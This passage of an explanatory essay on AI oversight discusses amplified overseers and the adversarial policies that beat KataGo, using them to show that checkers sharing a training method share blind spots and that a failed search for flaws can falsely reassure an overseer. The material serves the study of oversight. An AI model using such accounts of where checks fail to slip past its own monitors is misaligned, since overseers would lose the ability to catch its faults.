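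Hubinger doubts that the problem Olah predicts with alien concepts is as serious as it looks. He thinks the predicted decline in interpretability depends on assuming that the human overseer works unaided. An "amplified overseer", such as a person with AI assistants, might be able to interpret systems far past the human level. People would then need to learn less, and less quickly, because the assistants could do most of the interpreting.

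The search for flaws in KataGo supports the idea. In weeks or months of computing, a program found flaws that a large community of expert players had missed for years. The evidence is also easy to check, because anyone who knows the rules can replay the games and see that KataGo lost.

How much a checking program helps depends on what it is trained to do. If people had asked other strong Go programs to confirm KataGo's judgement of a ring, many would have made the same mistake, because the ring attack also works against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. Suppose that six programs each overlook a certain kind of fault 5 percent of the time. All six would overlook it about once in 64 million cases if their errors were independent, but once in 20 if they had the same blind spot.

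Tseng and colleagues suspect that the shared weakness comes from self-play, because a program that plays only opponents like itself is unlikely to explore strange positions. If so, a second checker trained the same way would add little. The adversary was useful because its aim was opposed to KataGo's, not because it was a better judge of Go.

A failed search for faults is also much less informative than a successful one. The version of KataGo trained on ring positions never lost to the original adversary. But a variant of that adversary, after further training that used 8 percent of the computing the defence had needed, won 92 percent of games against it. An overseer who relied on the first result would have approved a program that was still easy to beat.

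People would still have to decide what the checkers should look for and how thorough the checks must be before anyone trusts the system. They would also have to interpret the results, just as someone has to confirm that a Lean proof proves the intended theorem.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary shows why this requires knowledge of the domain. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through the area KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, apparently winning, and the adversary passed too. Under the scoring rules used for computer Go, the scattered stones prevented KataGo from counting most of its area, so the adversary won. It won 99.9 percent of games this way against KataGo playing without search.

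Human players would normally agree that the stray stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win. An automatic checker would score the attack as almost perfect, but a person who knows how people play Go has to decide whether KataGo misjudged the position or only the rules. When Wang and colleagues made KataGo keep playing until passing could no longer change the result, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.
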